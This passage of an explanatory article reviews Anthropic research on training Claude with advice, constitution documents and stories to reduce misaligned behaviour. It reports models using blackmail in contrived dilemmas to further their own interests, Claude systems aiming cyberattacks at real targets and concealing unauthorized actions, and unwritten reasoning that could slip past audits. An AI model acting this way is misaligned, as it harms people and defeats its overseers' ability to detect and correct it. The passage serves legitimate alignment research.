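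Advice by itself was not enough. As a last step in preparing the examples, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate rose to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So the quality of the answers mattered far more than the change of situation.

### Did the training carry over?

The separate audit covered a broader range of misbehaviour than the three dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, so by this measure it was a patch. The model trained on advice did best of those compared, which makes that training more like a generic mitigation.

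Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never used blackmail. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models differed in many other ways.

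Once developers have trained a model on material similar to a test, a good score on that test is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such narrow training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The advice experiment was not fully blind. To generate the examples, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many versions of their training data on the three dilemmas. Although the advice did not resemble the dilemmas, the researchers used them to help choose the method, so the broader audit is better evidence than the fall to 1%.

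Nobody planted the misbehaviour in these models, which removes the worry that the defence merely disturbed something fragile that researchers had just added. But researchers don't have the complete list of situations in which the models would misbehave that they would have if they had planted a trigger. The dilemmas are also artificial, and Engels and Nanda call the blackmail scenario "highly contrived".

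### Documents and stories

If reasons help, reading about the principles behind them might also help a model. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on these before teaching it to chat.

With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This can't be compared directly with the 1% for advice, because the test and the starting point were different. Neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail scenario, and many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations. They often narrated a character's thoughts, including how it handled criticism of itself or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 such stories to earlier sets of documents cut misbehaviour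 by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the stories' emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

A model might learn to recite its constitution without following it. The evidence is mixed. Models that remembered more facts about the constitution also tended to answer open questions better and use blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, so training had not fully led it to describe itself as the character in the documents.

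The improvement also survived further training. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The versions previously trained on the documents kept their advantage and continued to improve. Because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, it showed that the effect could last through normal development, but not that it would survive an attempt to train it away.

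Another experiment varied the training situations by adding tool descriptions and more complicated background instructions to ordinary chats that contained harmful requests. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the request. The gain was small but significant, and it again came from material that did not resemble the test.

Training on advice and on documents comes closer to a generic mitigation than the other defences here, because both reduced misbehaviour in situations not described in the training data. But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say they cannot rule out harmful actions in untested situations, even though Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas. They list adversarial testing as future work and report no attempt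 to train a model whose misbehaviour would survive the advice or the documents.

### A less hopeful assessment

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave reasons for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, on a team that studies what happens inside its models, and wrote that safety researchers increasingly need such work to understand misaligned behaviour and predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

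*Teaching Claude Why* shows how hard it is to anticipate the effects of training. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised that training on similar dilemmas helped so little, and they found better methods only after comparing many sets of training data. They say they don't fully understand why some of those methods work, which limits how well they can predict results in new settings.

Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the Claude models involved had probably received that training. If so, the training did not prevent these failures, though the incidents alone don't show how many others it prevented.

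Measuring whether a defence has carried over may also become harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An audit that relies on a model's written output could therefore miss a plan the model never writes down. Lindsey's team now prioritises methods that read a model's internal activity, as the sleeper-agent detector did. This makes the question Anthropic's researchers raised in 2024 more important, because a detector that works on planted deception is useful in practice only if it also works on deception that nobody planted.
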